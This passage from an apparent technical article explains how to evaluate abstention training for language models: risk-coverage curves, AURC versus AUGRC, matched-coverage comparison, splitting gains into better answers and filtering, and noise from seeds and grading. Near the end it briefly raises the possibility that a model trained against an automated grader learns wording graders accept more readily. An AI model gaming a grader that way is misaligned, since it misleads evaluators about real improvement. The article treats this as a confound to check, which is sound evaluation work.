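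Papers should also report how much computation each system uses. A model trained to abstain produces one response per question, while semantic entropy with ten samples requires eleven, plus the comparisons between them. That may be too much computation for deployment when a reasoning model writes up to 2,048 tokens per response, as one of Zhang and colleagues' models could. But the score can still help explain a result. If semantic entropy on the untuned model reaches the trained model's precision at the same coverage, filtering is enough to account for the gain.

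A baseline that works on one type of question may fail on another. A probe fitted on trivia may rely on patterns unrelated to errors in medicine. A cutoff that lets through 70% of trivia answers may let through almost all of the medical ones, or very few. Rabanser and Papernot found that filters fell further below perfect ordering on more heavily corrupted images, and on cancer-detection images from a different hospital. This evidence comes from images and artificial data, so it doesn't show how large the problem is for language models.

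Abstention training can fail in the same way, as it did when the R-Tuning model declined 91% of the mathematics problems. A fair test on new questions therefore leaves both systems unchanged, including the probe and its cutoff. If the evaluator then resets the cutoff so that both systems attempt the same share of questions, any remaining loss in the baseline's filtering comes from the probe's ranking rather than a badly placed cutoff.

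## Risk-coverage curves and comparison at matched coverage

An evaluator can set the untuned model's coverage anywhere from zero to 100% by moving the cutoff on the model's confidence. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each coverage, so the evaluator can read off the untuned model's risk at a trained model's coverage.

### A curve from ten answers

Suppose an untuned model answers ten questions. From most to least confident, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right and wrong. If the system keeps only the k most confident answers, for each k from 1 to 10, its coverage and risk are:

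| Coverage | Answer added | Wrong answers kept | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | Wrong | 1 | 25.0% |
| 50% | Right | 1 | 20.0% |
| 60% | Right | 1 | 16.7% |
| 70% | Wrong | 2 | 28.6% |
| 80% | Wrong | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% | Right | 3 | 33.3% |
| 100% | Wrong | 4 | 40.0% |

Risk jumps when a wrong answer enters and drifts down as right answers dilute it.

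The average of the ten risks is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Here it is 2.01/10, or about 0.20. Lower is better, and an uninformative ranking of the same answers would average 0.40.

Now suppose abstention training produces a model that attempts five of these questions and gets four right. Its precision is 80%, compared with the untuned model's 60%. The untuned model's five most confident answers also include four right ones, so a confidence threshold on that model would have given the same precision at the same coverage without abstention training.

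### Matching the number of attempts

To match coverage, Zhang and colleagues count the trained model's right and wrong answers to get k, the number of questions it attempted. They then keep the untuned model's k most confident answers from the same full set of questions, breaking ties at random, and compare the share of wrong answers in the two groups of k answers.

Ties can add a lot of randomness to the measured risk. If the fifth, sixth and seventh answers in the example had the same score, any of the three could take fifth place, and one of them is wrong. Picking one at random gives a risk of either 20% or 40%, with an average of 27%. The evaluator can calculate that average directly instead. This helps most with semantic entropy, which produces many ties.

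Matching can reveal an advantage that the check on published counts misses. Suppose the trained model attempts eight questions and gets six right. Total correct is still six, so a perfect filter could have done as well. But only five of the untuned model's eight most confident answers are right, so its risk is 37.5%, compared with 25% for the trained model. The trained model has beaten a practical filter, but this comparison alone does not show whether it answered better or chose its questions better.

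A model trained to abstain has fixed coverage, so it appears as a single point on the graph, while a thresholded model traces a curve as its threshold varies. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) can't be computed from a single point, and a lower risk at 50% coverage doesn't imply a lower risk at 20% or 90%.

Retraining a model with different rewards for abstaining may produce too few distinct levels of coverage to trace a useful curve. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TruthRL, varying the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1. When an abstention also earned −1, the trained models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further, to −0.75, −0.5 and 0, changed coverage only a little, and not always downward, so the five training runs gave little more choice of coverage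 than two would have.

### Adding a threshold to the trained model

A developer could also put a confidence threshold on top of the trained model, but this can only lower its coverage, because there are no answers to score for the questions the model declines. For the model that attempts five questions out of ten, the curve runs from zero to 50% coverage. Extending the curve would require making the model answer the questions it declines, perhaps with a different prompt, which could change its other answers too.

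Zhang and colleagues drew such one-sided curves for Qwen3-8B after TruthRL training with an abstention reward of 0. They kept the model's abstentions and fitted a new probe only to the questions it answered. The curves ended at the model's coverage, which was 78% on TriviaQA, 50% on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) and 20% on PopQA. For comparison, they trained the same starting model for accuracy alone and fitted a separate probe to it, which produced full curves.

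On TriviaQA, the two curves largely overlapped. On the other two question sets, the TruthRL model with a probe was competitive, and sometimes better, at low coverage, while the accuracy-trained model did better near the top of their shared coverage range. The advantage at low coverage may arise because the model's own abstentions and the probe catch different errors, which would make an answer that passes both more likely to be correct. This is only one model, and the results differ by question set, so the diagnostic doesn't show that either approach is better overall.

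The limit on coverage is more certain. On PopQA, no cutoff could make the TruthRL model attempt more than about a fifth of the questions. The area under a one-sided curve is also not comparable with a full AURC, which includes the high-coverage region where risk is usually greatest, so the two curves can be compared fairly only over the coverage range they share.

### What the summary areas measure

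AURC is a reasonable way to compare two thresholded systems, but it depends both on how many answers are right and on how well the confidence score ranks them. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, introduced excess AURC, which subtracts the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would give. If a share r of n answers is wrong, that area is

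AURC* = (1/n) × Σ i / (n(1 − r) + i), for i from 1 to rn

In the example, a perfect ranking puts the six right answers first, so the risk stays at zero until the four wrong ones enter, then rises to 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10. The area under this curve is 0.113, so excess AURC is 0.201 − 0.113 = 0.088. Rabanser and Papernot point out that excess AURC equals the gap between the real curve and the perfect-filter ceiling, summed over all coverages.

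Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different area. They divide the number of wrong answers kept by the number of all questions, instead of by the number of answers kept, and call the result generalized risk. The area under its curve is AUGRC. If acc is the untuned model's forced accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

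To derive the formula, we draw two answers at random and use the first answer's confidence as the cutoff. The formula gives the probability that the second answer is wrong but still accepted. If the first answer is right, the second must be wrong and have higher confidence, which gives the first term. If both answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², the second has higher confidence half the time, which gives the second term.

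The ten answers contain 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right one ranks higher in 19 of them. AUROC is therefore 19/24, or 0.79, and AUGRC is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. (Averaging the ten generalized risks gives 0.15 instead, because the formula treats the curve as continuous. The difference shrinks as the number of questions grows.)

Two variations on the example show how the measures differ. In the first, the model still gets six answers right, but the wrong ones are at ranks 2, 8, 9 and 10. In the second, the answers keep their original order, but training corrects the errors at ranks 8 and 10.

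| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten answers | 60% | 0.79 | 0.201 | 0.088 | 0.13 |
| One very confident error | 60% | 0.79 | 0.258 | 0.145 | 0.13 |
| Two errors corrected | 80% | 0.50 | 0.157 | 0.126 | 0.10 |

The last row shows why AUROC alone can fail to reflect better answers. After the two corrections, risk is no higher at any coverage and lower from 80% coverage upward, but AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.50, the level of random guessing. The corrected errors had been near the bottom of the ranking, below nearly every right answer, and the two remaining errors are the ones the score ranked too high. Excess AURC also gets worse. AURC and AUGRC both improve because they depend directly on accuracy.

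The formula also shows how much AUROC can fall before it cancels out a gain in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, AUROC can fall from 0.79 to about 0.60 before AUGRC gets worse. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in real models. Training for accuracy reduced AURC in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, and AUROC fell in many of those 28.

### The objection to AURC

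The row with one very confident error illustrates Traub and colleagues' main objection to AURC. Accuracy and AUROC are the same as in the original example, but AURC is more than a quarter higher. A wrong answer at rank t adds 1/k to the risk at every k from t onward, so among N answers it contributes

(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) / N

to AURC. With ten answers, an error at the top contributes 0.293 and an error at the bottom 0.01, a ratio of 29 to 1. For the average of the ten generalized risks, the contribution is (N − t + 1)/N², and the ratio is 10 to 1. (Traub and colleagues' appendix prints N − t − 1, which would give an error at the bottom a negative weight.)

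The imbalance grows with the size of the test. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show that with unlimited data, AURC is an error rate in which each error has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers whose confidence is no higher than that of the error. The weight is 0.69 at the median confidence and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it has no upper limit. An error at the 99th percentile counts almost seven times as much as one at the median, compared with about twice as much in AUGRC.

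Traub and colleagues show this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. Four very confident errors out of the better method's 446 produced the early peaks in its risk curve. The photographs behind such confident errors were often ambiguous or mislabeled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets.

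Question answering has a similar problem when the grader marks right answers wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, graded short answers by exact match with a list of accepted answers, and then reviewed 150 responses. They judged 40 of the 62 responses that exact match had marked wrong to be right. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so it doesn't give the overall rate of grading errors. Still, a model may well be very confident in a right answer that the list omits, and AURC would count that answer as one of the model's worst errors.

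Whether the heavy weighting is a flaw depends partly on the purpose. An operator who plans to release only the most confident tenth of answers has good reason to care about errors among those answers. AUGRC seems the better choice for ranking methods in general, particularly when labels are imperfect. Neither area is needed to judge a single trained model, since risk at matched coverage compares it directly with the baseline.

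### Unusable outputs

Some outputs contain no answer to grade, perhaps because the model reached its length limit. Suppose an untuned model gives 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 unusable outputs on 100 questions. If the evaluator counts the unusable outputs as errors, risk is 40% at full coverage. If the evaluator counts them as abstentions, risk is 33% at 90% coverage. Dropping those ten questions gives a risk of 33% at full coverage, but on a test of only 90 questions.

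Zhang and colleagues drop such questions for every method, partly because an unusable output has no meaningful confidence score, so its place in the ranking would be arbitrary. Both k and coverage must then be based on the remaining questions, and adding another method can change which questions remain.

In their experiments with Qwen3-14B, Terven and colleagues counted an unusable output as an error if the model itself decided whether to answer, but as an abstention if a separate filter decided, because the filter rejected such outputs. This is realistic, since a deployed filter could catch unusable outputs, but it gives the filter an advantage unrelated to how well it ranks answers. Whatever rule a paper uses, it should report how many unusable outputs each system produced.

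### Chance in the questions and in the training

A difference in risk on one test set may be due to chance. A paired bootstrap estimates how much that difference would vary across test sets. The evaluator draws questions from the test set at random, with replacement, to form a new set of the same size, calculates the difference between the two systems on it, and repeats this thousands of times. Both systems must be scored on the same redrawn questions so that the variation from questions that are hard for both cancels out. In a matched comparison, each round should also recount the trained model's attempts and reselect the baseline's top k answers.

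Training also introduces chance variation, since two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce noticeably different models. Terven and colleagues trained every variant with three seeds and resampled both questions and seeds 10,000 times. They compared systems with a score that penalizes wrong answers. Because they planned five comparisons, they used 99% intervals to keep the overall confidence at about 95%.

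Two of their results on TriviaQA show why the seeds matter. A learned selector (a separately trained scorer that decides which of the original model's answers to release) beat a calibrated threshold on P(True) by 0.018, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.026. A change to the reinforcement learning reward had twice the average benefit, 0.036, but its interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084. The benefit was 0.051 and 0.075 with two of the seeds and −0.019 with the third. Someone who had trained with only one of the first two seeds would probably have reported a clear improvement. Even three seeds are very few, and one bootstrap round in nine draws the same seed three times.

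### Very low coverage and pooled risk

Risk estimates become unreliable when a system releases few answers. For k released answers and a risk of r, the standard error is about √(r(1 − r)/k), so at a risk of 20% it is 9 percentage points for 20 answers and 0.9 points for 2,000. At the stricter of Terven and colleagues' two cutoffs, the threshold on P(True) released answers to only two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, both right, and one of 500 from Natural Questions, which was wrong. The recorded risks of 0% and 100% are therefore uninformative. Two right answers out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true risk of up to 78%.

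Such figures can do real damage in an average. On TriviaQA, the two filters had these risks:

| | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff | Average of the two | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on P(True) | 23.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 23.0% |
| Learned selector | 16.2% | 11.3% | 13.8% | 14.5% |

The simple average makes the threshold look safer than the selector, because the threshold's two answers at the stricter cutoff count as much as its roughly 800 at the looser one. Terven and colleagues instead divide all the errors by all the answers released, which makes the selector look safer. The results at the looser cutoff alone also favor the selector. Both systems released answers to about 40% of the questions there, so their coverage was close to matched, and the selector's risk was almost 7 points lower.

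Pooling isn't always the better choice, because it lets the largest question set dominate when the sets differ greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues give each of their nine combinations of model and question set equal weight, which is reasonable because each risk is estimated from hundreds or thousands of answers.

### Setting the cutoff after or before the test

Keeping the untuned model's top k test answers means setting the cutoff after seeing their scores, which an operator can't do in deployment.

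Terven and colleagues tested their filters with cutoffs fixed beforehand. They used 500 held-out TriviaQA questions to convert each score into an estimated probability of being right. At the looser cutoff, they released only answers with an estimate above 65%, so fewer than 35% of the released answers would be wrong if the estimates were accurate. On new TriviaQA questions, the threshold on P(True) met this standard, with 23% of released answers wrong. On Natural Questions, with the same conversion, it released answers to 21% of the questions, and 63% of those answers were wrong. The learned selector did better, but 46% of its released answers were wrong.

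Matching by rank would not have revealed this failure, because it sets a new cutoff for each question set and never checks whether the estimated probabilities agree with observed accuracy. It is acceptable when the only aim is to explain a precision gain. A claim that a threshold would be safe to deploy also needs results with a cutoff fixed in advance, preferably on questions from a different source.

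## Splitting a precision gain into better answers and better selection

A trained model can beat a confidence threshold at the same coverage by answering better, by choosing better which questions to answer, or both. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs the untuned model's forced answer to every question, paired with the trained model's answer or abstention on the same question.

### The two-term split

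Let P be the trained model's precision and a the untuned model's forced accuracy on all questions. Let a_A be the untuned model's accuracy on only those questions that the trained model attempted. Then

P − a = (P − a_A) + (a_A − a)

The answering gain, G_ans = P − a_A, compares the two models on the same questions, so it is zero unless some answers changed. The filtering effect, a_A − a, uses only the untuned model's answers, so it is zero unless the attempted questions were easier or harder for that model than the rest.

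In the filtering history from the opening example, the untuned model got 48 of the 60 attempted questions right, so a_A is 80% and the whole 20-point rise comes from filtering. In the correction history, it got 36 of the 60 right, so a_A is 60% and the whole rise is answering gain. The earlier split of R-Tuning-R's result on ParaRel into 34 points from selection and 14 from changed answers used the same calculation.

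### The table of transitions

Sorting each question by what happened before and after training shows where both terms come from. Here is an invented model with 100 questions:

| Untuned answer | Trained model right | Trained model wrong | Trained model declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Wrong | 6 | 18 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The untuned model attempts 100 questions and gets 60 right, for a precision of 60%. The trained model attempts 80 of them and gets 60 right, for a precision of 75%. On those same 80 questions, the untuned model gets 56 right, or 70%. Of the 15-point rise in precision, 10 points therefore come from filtering and 5 from better answers. Both models get 60 questions right in total, so readers could not tell from the published counts that any answer improved.

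Zhang and colleagues use this table to derive an identity for risk. The untuned model gave 40 wrong answers. Training corrected 6 of them and broke 2 right answers, and the trained model declined another 16 questions that the untuned model had wrong. That leaves 40 − (6 − 2) − 16 = 20 wrong answers. Dividing each number by the count of attempted questions gives

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

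Here r₀ is the untuned model's risk when it answers every question, and G_dis is the rejection precision, the share of declined questions that the untuned model would have answered wrongly. In the example, G_ans is (6 − 2)/80 = 0.05 and G_dis is 16/20 = 0.80. The risk is therefore 0.40/0.80 − 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.25.

A rejection precision of 80% is good only if the untuned model is wrong much less often than that. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies models that can abandon a line of reasoning partway through, uses the same quantity under the name "abstention precision" and plots it against the base error rate, because a method that abstains at random scores exactly that rate. The same comparison appears if we rewrite the filtering effect in terms of G_dis:

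a_A − a = ((1 − c)/c) × (G_dis − r₀)

In the example, this is 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.10. The factor (1 − c)/c rises from 0.25 at 80% coverage to 4 at 20% coverage, so a small difference in G_dis has a much larger effect when a model declines most questions.

Tables like this one are older than the identity. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) used a three-by-three version with an extra category for questions that the untuned model already declined, which an evaluator needs whenever the baseline isn't fully forced. The paper calculated two scores from it. For a fully forced baseline, the prudence score is the share declined among questions that the untuned model got wrong and the trained model did not correct. The over-conservativeness score is the share declined among questions the untuned model got right. In the invented example these are 16/34, or 47%, and 4/60,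 or 7%. Neither score measures corrections, which the paper left to future work, and it used overall accuracy to check for broken answers. The two scores therefore describe selection and give little information about the answering gain.

### TruthRL on TriviaQA

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TruthRL and tested it on TriviaQA. The trained model attempted 72.70% of the questions with a risk of 16.21%. Its G_ans was 6.13 points and its G_dis 86.23%. Solving the identity for r₀ gives 39.8%, so the untuned model's forced accuracy was 60.2%. Precision therefore rose about 23.6 points, to 83.8%. Better answers contributed 6.1 points of that gain and filtering contributed 17.4.

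Per 1,000 questions, the untuned model got 398 wrong. The trained model declined 235 of these and corrected a net 45 others, which left 118 wrong answers in 727 attempts. It also declined 38 questions that the untuned model had answered correctly. The number of correct answers rose by only 45 − 38 = 7 per 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points.

This just passes the count test, but the margin is too small to rely on. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference between two models is close to √(a(1 − a)/N). For TriviaQA's 11,313 test questions that is about 0.46 points, so a rise of 0.7 could easily be luck. The answering gain is much more secure, because it is more than ten times the standard error that the same rule gives for the attempted questions, about half a point.

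The identity also explains why TruthRL's lead over a threshold depends heavily on the confidence score. At a fixed coverage, r₀/c is the same for both systems, and G_ans is zero for a threshold, so any difference in risk must come from TruthRL's G_ans or from a difference in G_dis.

| Score used for the threshold | G_dis | Risk | TruthRL's lead in points | Lead from answers | Lead from selection |
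|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 43.75% | 38.3% | 22.1 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| P(True) | 75.42% | 26.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 86.83% | 22.1% | 5.9 | 6.1 | −0.2 |

Comparing TruthRL only with log-probability would suggest that the model had mostly learned when to abstain. With semantic entropy as the baseline, the contribution from selection is slightly negative, and better answers account for all of TruthRL's lead in precision.

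### All nine combinations

Zhang and colleagues ran the same analysis on three models and three question sets. TruthRL's G_dis averaged 84.29% over the nine combinations, well above the earlier averages for log-probability and P(True) but almost identical to semantic entropy's 84.64%. G_ans was positive in all nine and averaged 5.07 points. They conclude that abstention training beats a strong threshold mainly because the trained model answers better.

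Their published figures also allow the two-term split for each combination. All columns after coverage are in percentage points, and the last is TruthRL's lead in risk over a semantic-entropy threshold:

| Model and question set | Coverage | Rise in precision | Answering gain | Filtering effect | Lead over threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 50.6% | 26.4 | 6.5 | 19.9 | 5.8 |
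| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 19.7% | 51.4 | 5.3 | 46.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 72.7% | 23.6 | 6.1 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 50.5% | 26.0 | 4.7 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.1% | 46.2 | 1.2 | 45.0 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 78.1% | 17.5 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 77.5% | 15.2 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 43.4% | 37.4 | 9.1 | 28.2 | 9.8 |
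| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 90.1% | 8.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Average | 55.8% | 28.0 | 5.1 | 22.9 | 4.4 |

More than four-fifths of the average gain over the untuned model's forced accuracy comes from filtering. But a good threshold on the untuned model can do nearly all of the same filtering, so the gain over that thresholded model comes essentially all from better answers. Describing a gain as "mostly filtering" or "mostly better answers" is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

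TruthRL did worse than semantic entropy only with Qwen3-8B on PopQA. Its answers there were slightly better than the untuned model's, and its G_dis was only 1.04 points lower than the threshold's. But at 20% coverage the identity multiplies that shortfall by about 4, which adds 4.1 points of risk and outweighs the answering gain. The same multiplication makes the average lead smaller than the average answering gain, even though the average G_dis values are almost equal.

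The answering gain also needs careful reading at low coverage, because it is measured as a share of attempted questions. Qwen2.5-7B attempts a fifth of the questions on PopQA, so a gain of 5.3 points is about one extra right answer per 100 questions asked.

### The split depends on the order

The two-term split filters the untuned model's answers first and changes the answers afterward. An evaluator could equally well do it the other way round. If a′ is the trained model's forced accuracy on all questions, then

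P − a = (a′ − a) + (P − a′)

where a′ − a is now the contribution of better answers and P − a′ the contribution of filtering. The two orders can disagree badly.

Suppose an untuned model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Training corrects 10 wrong answers and breaks 10 right ones, so the trained model would still get 60 right if forced to answer everything. It declines 20 questions: the 10 it broke and 10 that both models get wrong. It gets 60 of the remaining 80 right, a precision of 75%. The untuned model got 50 of those 80 right, or 62.5%. If we count the filtering first, the filtering effect is 2.5 points and the answering gain is 12.5. If we count the change in answers first, the answering gain is zero and the filtering effect is 15 points, because the trained model is no better at answering all 100 questions and gains precision only by withholding wrong answers.

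The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa addressed this problem in 1955 with a way to split the difference between two groups' rates, such as death rates, into a part due to the groups' composition and a part due to different rates within each category. Economists use the related Oaxaca-Blinder method to study wage gaps. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of Oaxaca-Blinder. Both methods need a reference group, and the size of each part depends on which group the analyst chooses.

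Kitagawa's two-part version uses the average of the two groups as its reference. We can apply it here by treating "attempted" and "declined" as the two categories of question. The 15-point gain then splits into 6.25 points from answers and 8.75 from filtering, each halfway between the values given by the two orders. Her three-part version reports the overlap separately as an interaction, which gives zero points for answers, 2.5 for filtering and 12.5 for the interaction. The interaction arises here because the trained model attempted the questions whose answers had improved and declined those whose answers had got worse.

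Filtering first is the natural choice for judging whether a threshold on the untuned model would have been enough, because it attributes to filtering exactly the gain a filter could have produced on the old answers. It is less reliable for judging whether training made the model better at answering in general. Some of TruthRL's 5.07 points could come from the kind of reshuffling in the example, and the published transitions are not enough to determine how much.

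To settle this directly, we would need the trained model's forced answers to the questions it declined. Without them, we can't see any corrections on those questions, which is why the correction history is consistent with a forced accuracy of either 72% or 80% for the same G_ans. Training the same model without the option to abstain gives indirect evidence.

### Small net changes can hide large ones

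G_ans subtracts broken answers from corrected ones, so a gain of 5 points could mean 5% corrected and none broken, or 20% corrected and 15% broken. The second case would hurt users who relied on the broken answers. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count corrected and broken answers separately when they compare models before and after further training, because they argue that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

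*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how large the opposing changes can be. Cacioli asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its successor Qwen3-8B the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but answers got reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. The comparison is between two generations of a model, so the changes from a single round of abstention training may well be smaller.

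*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) found a similar contrast between two abstention methods for models that answer questions about images. On one set of new images, EmbLoRA had higher net accuracy because it corrected more answers, while ReFrain abstained correctly more often and kept every answer the original model got right. Once the evaluator has the table, reporting corrected and broken answers separately takes no extra work.

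### Changes that appear without any training

A model can appear to correct and break answers when nothing about it has changed. Zhang and colleagues generated the untuned model's answers separately for different confidence scores, always with greedy decoding. G_ans should have been zero for every threshold, but it was 0.25 points in one case and 0.32 in another, both with Qwen3-8B. An answering gain of a few tenths of a point therefore can't be interpreted, but TruthRL's smallest gain was 1.19 points.

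These differences arise even though greedy decoding involves no random choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces them to rounding. The type and number of processors, and how many questions they handle at once, can change the rounding enough to alter which token ranks first, after which the responses diverge. Running the model at higher numerical precision removed nearly all the variation.

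Individual outcomes vary more between runs than the net change in correct answers does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports greedy reruns of four unchanged models on 6,596 rewordings of school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes flipped, about evenly in both directions. If 1% of answers were corrected and 1% broken after training, an evaluator would therefore have no reason to attribute either change to the training.

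Evaluations that sample tokens at random produce many more flips. The model in the earlier example had an even chance on each of 40 of its 100 questions and averaged 60 right answers. On a second run, about 10 of its right answers would become wrong and about 10 of its wrong answers would become right.

Guessing has the same effect on multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. The expected share of questions that flip by chance is then

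(1 − a_before)(1 − a_after)/(k − 1)

in each direction. With four options and 60% accuracy both times, that is 5.3% corrected and 5.3% broken. These flips cancel on average in the net change, but lucky guesses also limit G_dis. A model that declined only the questions on which it would have guessed among four options would still withhold a right answer a quarter of the time, so its rejection precision would be about 75%, although every abstention was appropriate.

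Sampling more answers per question would help identify which results reliably changed. Cacioli compared single greedy answers with ten samples per question for two versions of Llama. The greedy result changed on 329 questions, but 83 of those showed no reliable change in the samples. The samples showed a reliable change on 425 questions, including 179 where the greedy result stayed the same. Wang likewise found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between a model's own answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions.

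### Choosing questions by a noisy result

Chance flips cancel only if the evaluator counts them in both directions. Papers often look only at the questions the untuned model "knew", meaning those it got right, and report how many the trained model got wrong. In the example with 40 even-chance questions, the same model would get about 10 of the 60 "known" questions wrong on a second run, which looks like a 17% loss of knowledge. It would also get about 10 of the 40 "unknown" questions right, which looks like a 25% improvement. Both changes are regression to the mean, because questions selected for a lucky or unlucky result will, on average, have a less extreme result the next time.

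The effect can be very large on hard questions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) selected problems that Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku had solved once, then had the unchanged model try them again. On the second try, it got 59% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, wrong, and 83% of those from HLE, a collection of very difficult expert questions. If the model had been trained between the two runs, researchers could have mistaken these errors for severe forgetting.

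The evaluator can avoid the problem by using one set of the untuned model's answers to decide which questions count as known, and a fresh set as the baseline for counting changes. Requiring several correct samples also helps. For example, one of the methods Yang and colleagues used to build training labels counted a question as known only if the share of correct samples reached a threshold. The two-term split avoids this bias when the trained model's abstentions determine the attempted questions, because that choice doesn't depend on whether the untuned model's recorded test answers happened to be correct.

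### Grading errors

A grading error can also create a false transition. If a grader rejects a right answer before training and accepts the same answer in different words afterward, the table records a correction. If the trained model declines that question instead, the table records a wrong answer withheld, which raises G_dis.

Zhang and colleagues checked their grader, the language model gpt-oss-20b, against human labels on 300 outputs, 100 each from the untuned model, the accuracy-trained model and the TruthRL model. The grader agreed with the human labels on 91% of the outputs. In 25 of the 27 disagreements it denied credit for a right answer, and in only one did it accept an output that wasn't right. They take this as evidence that the low risks were not the result of a lenient grader, which seems correct.

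For the answering gain, it matters more whether the grader is equally strict before and after training. A model rewarded by one automated grader might learn to use wording that graders in general accept more readily, and the evaluation would count this as better answering. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by using different graders for training and testing. The check also showed no sign of the problem, since the grader wrongly rejected 8 of the 100 untuned outputs and 8 of the 100 from TruthRL.

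But with 100 outputs per group, the 95% margin on the difference between those two rates is about ±7.5 points. That is larger than the average answering gain of 5.07 points, so the check is too small to rule out that a change in grading accounts for a substantial part of the gain. A more efficient check would focus on the corrected and broken answers, since only these determine G_ans. People could grade a few hundred of these pairs of answers without knowing which model gave which, along with a smaller sample of pairs whose grades didn't change, to catch transitions the grader missed.

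## Training the same model without the option to abstain

A genuine improvement in a model's answers can have nothing to do with learning to abstain. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, training with TruthRL corrected a net five answers per 100 attempted, on average, but the reward for abstaining was only one part of that training. The model also practiced on thousands of questions from the same collection as the test questions, and a grader checked each attempt against a reference answer. It practiced reasoning before answering and using the required answer format. Any of these could improve the answers of a model that never abstained.

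For an accuracy-only control, the evaluator trains a second copy of the same starting model on the same data, with no reward or label for abstaining, and then adds a confidence threshold. If the copy has the same risk as the abstention-trained model at the same coverage, the gain did not depend on teaching the model to abstain.

### What the control changes

Zhang and colleagues built this control for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models answered questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA without documents or search tools. They trained each model separately on each question set, using 10,000 questions for Natural Questions, 10,000 for TriviaQA and 5,000 for PopQA. The test sets contained 3,610, 11,313 and 9,011 questions, respectively.

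In the control, the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", so the model gains nothing by abstaining. TruthRL uses a separate reward for abstaining, which Zhang and colleagues set to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 in different runs. Both kinds of training used GRPO with five responses per question, eight passes through the data and the same grader.

Both rewards favor correct answers. Suppose one of the five responses is right and four are wrong. The control's training gives the right answer a score of 2.0 and each wrong one −0.5. If two of the wrong answers had been abstentions, TruthRL with a reward of 0 for abstaining would give the right answer 1.6, each abstention about 0.3 and each wrong answer about −1.1. The right answer gets the highest score in both cases, so we should expect both models to answer better after training.

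The comparison is imperfect because only TruthRL's prompt offers "I don't know" as a reply. A model trained with TruthRL's prompt and the control's reward, which gives −1 for abstaining, could show how much the prompt's wording matters. Zhang and colleagues trained such models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but used them only to study coverage.

### Results at matched coverage

After training, Zhang and colleagues applied a threshold to the control, using either semantic entropy or a probe refitted to the trained model. They compared it with R-Tuning, the three versions of TruthRL, and UCPO (uncertainty-aware policy optimization), a 2026 reinforcement learning method that recalculates the credit for abstaining as training proceeds.

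Each row below gives the mean risk over the nine combinations of model and question set, measured at the coverage of the method named on the left. Coverage differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Abstention method | Mean coverage | Its risk | Untuned, semantic entropy | Untuned, probe | Control, semantic entropy | Control, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 28.98% | 23.61% | 24.77% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
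| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 55.4% | 28.08% | 31.40% | 31.46% | 27.46% | 25.95% |
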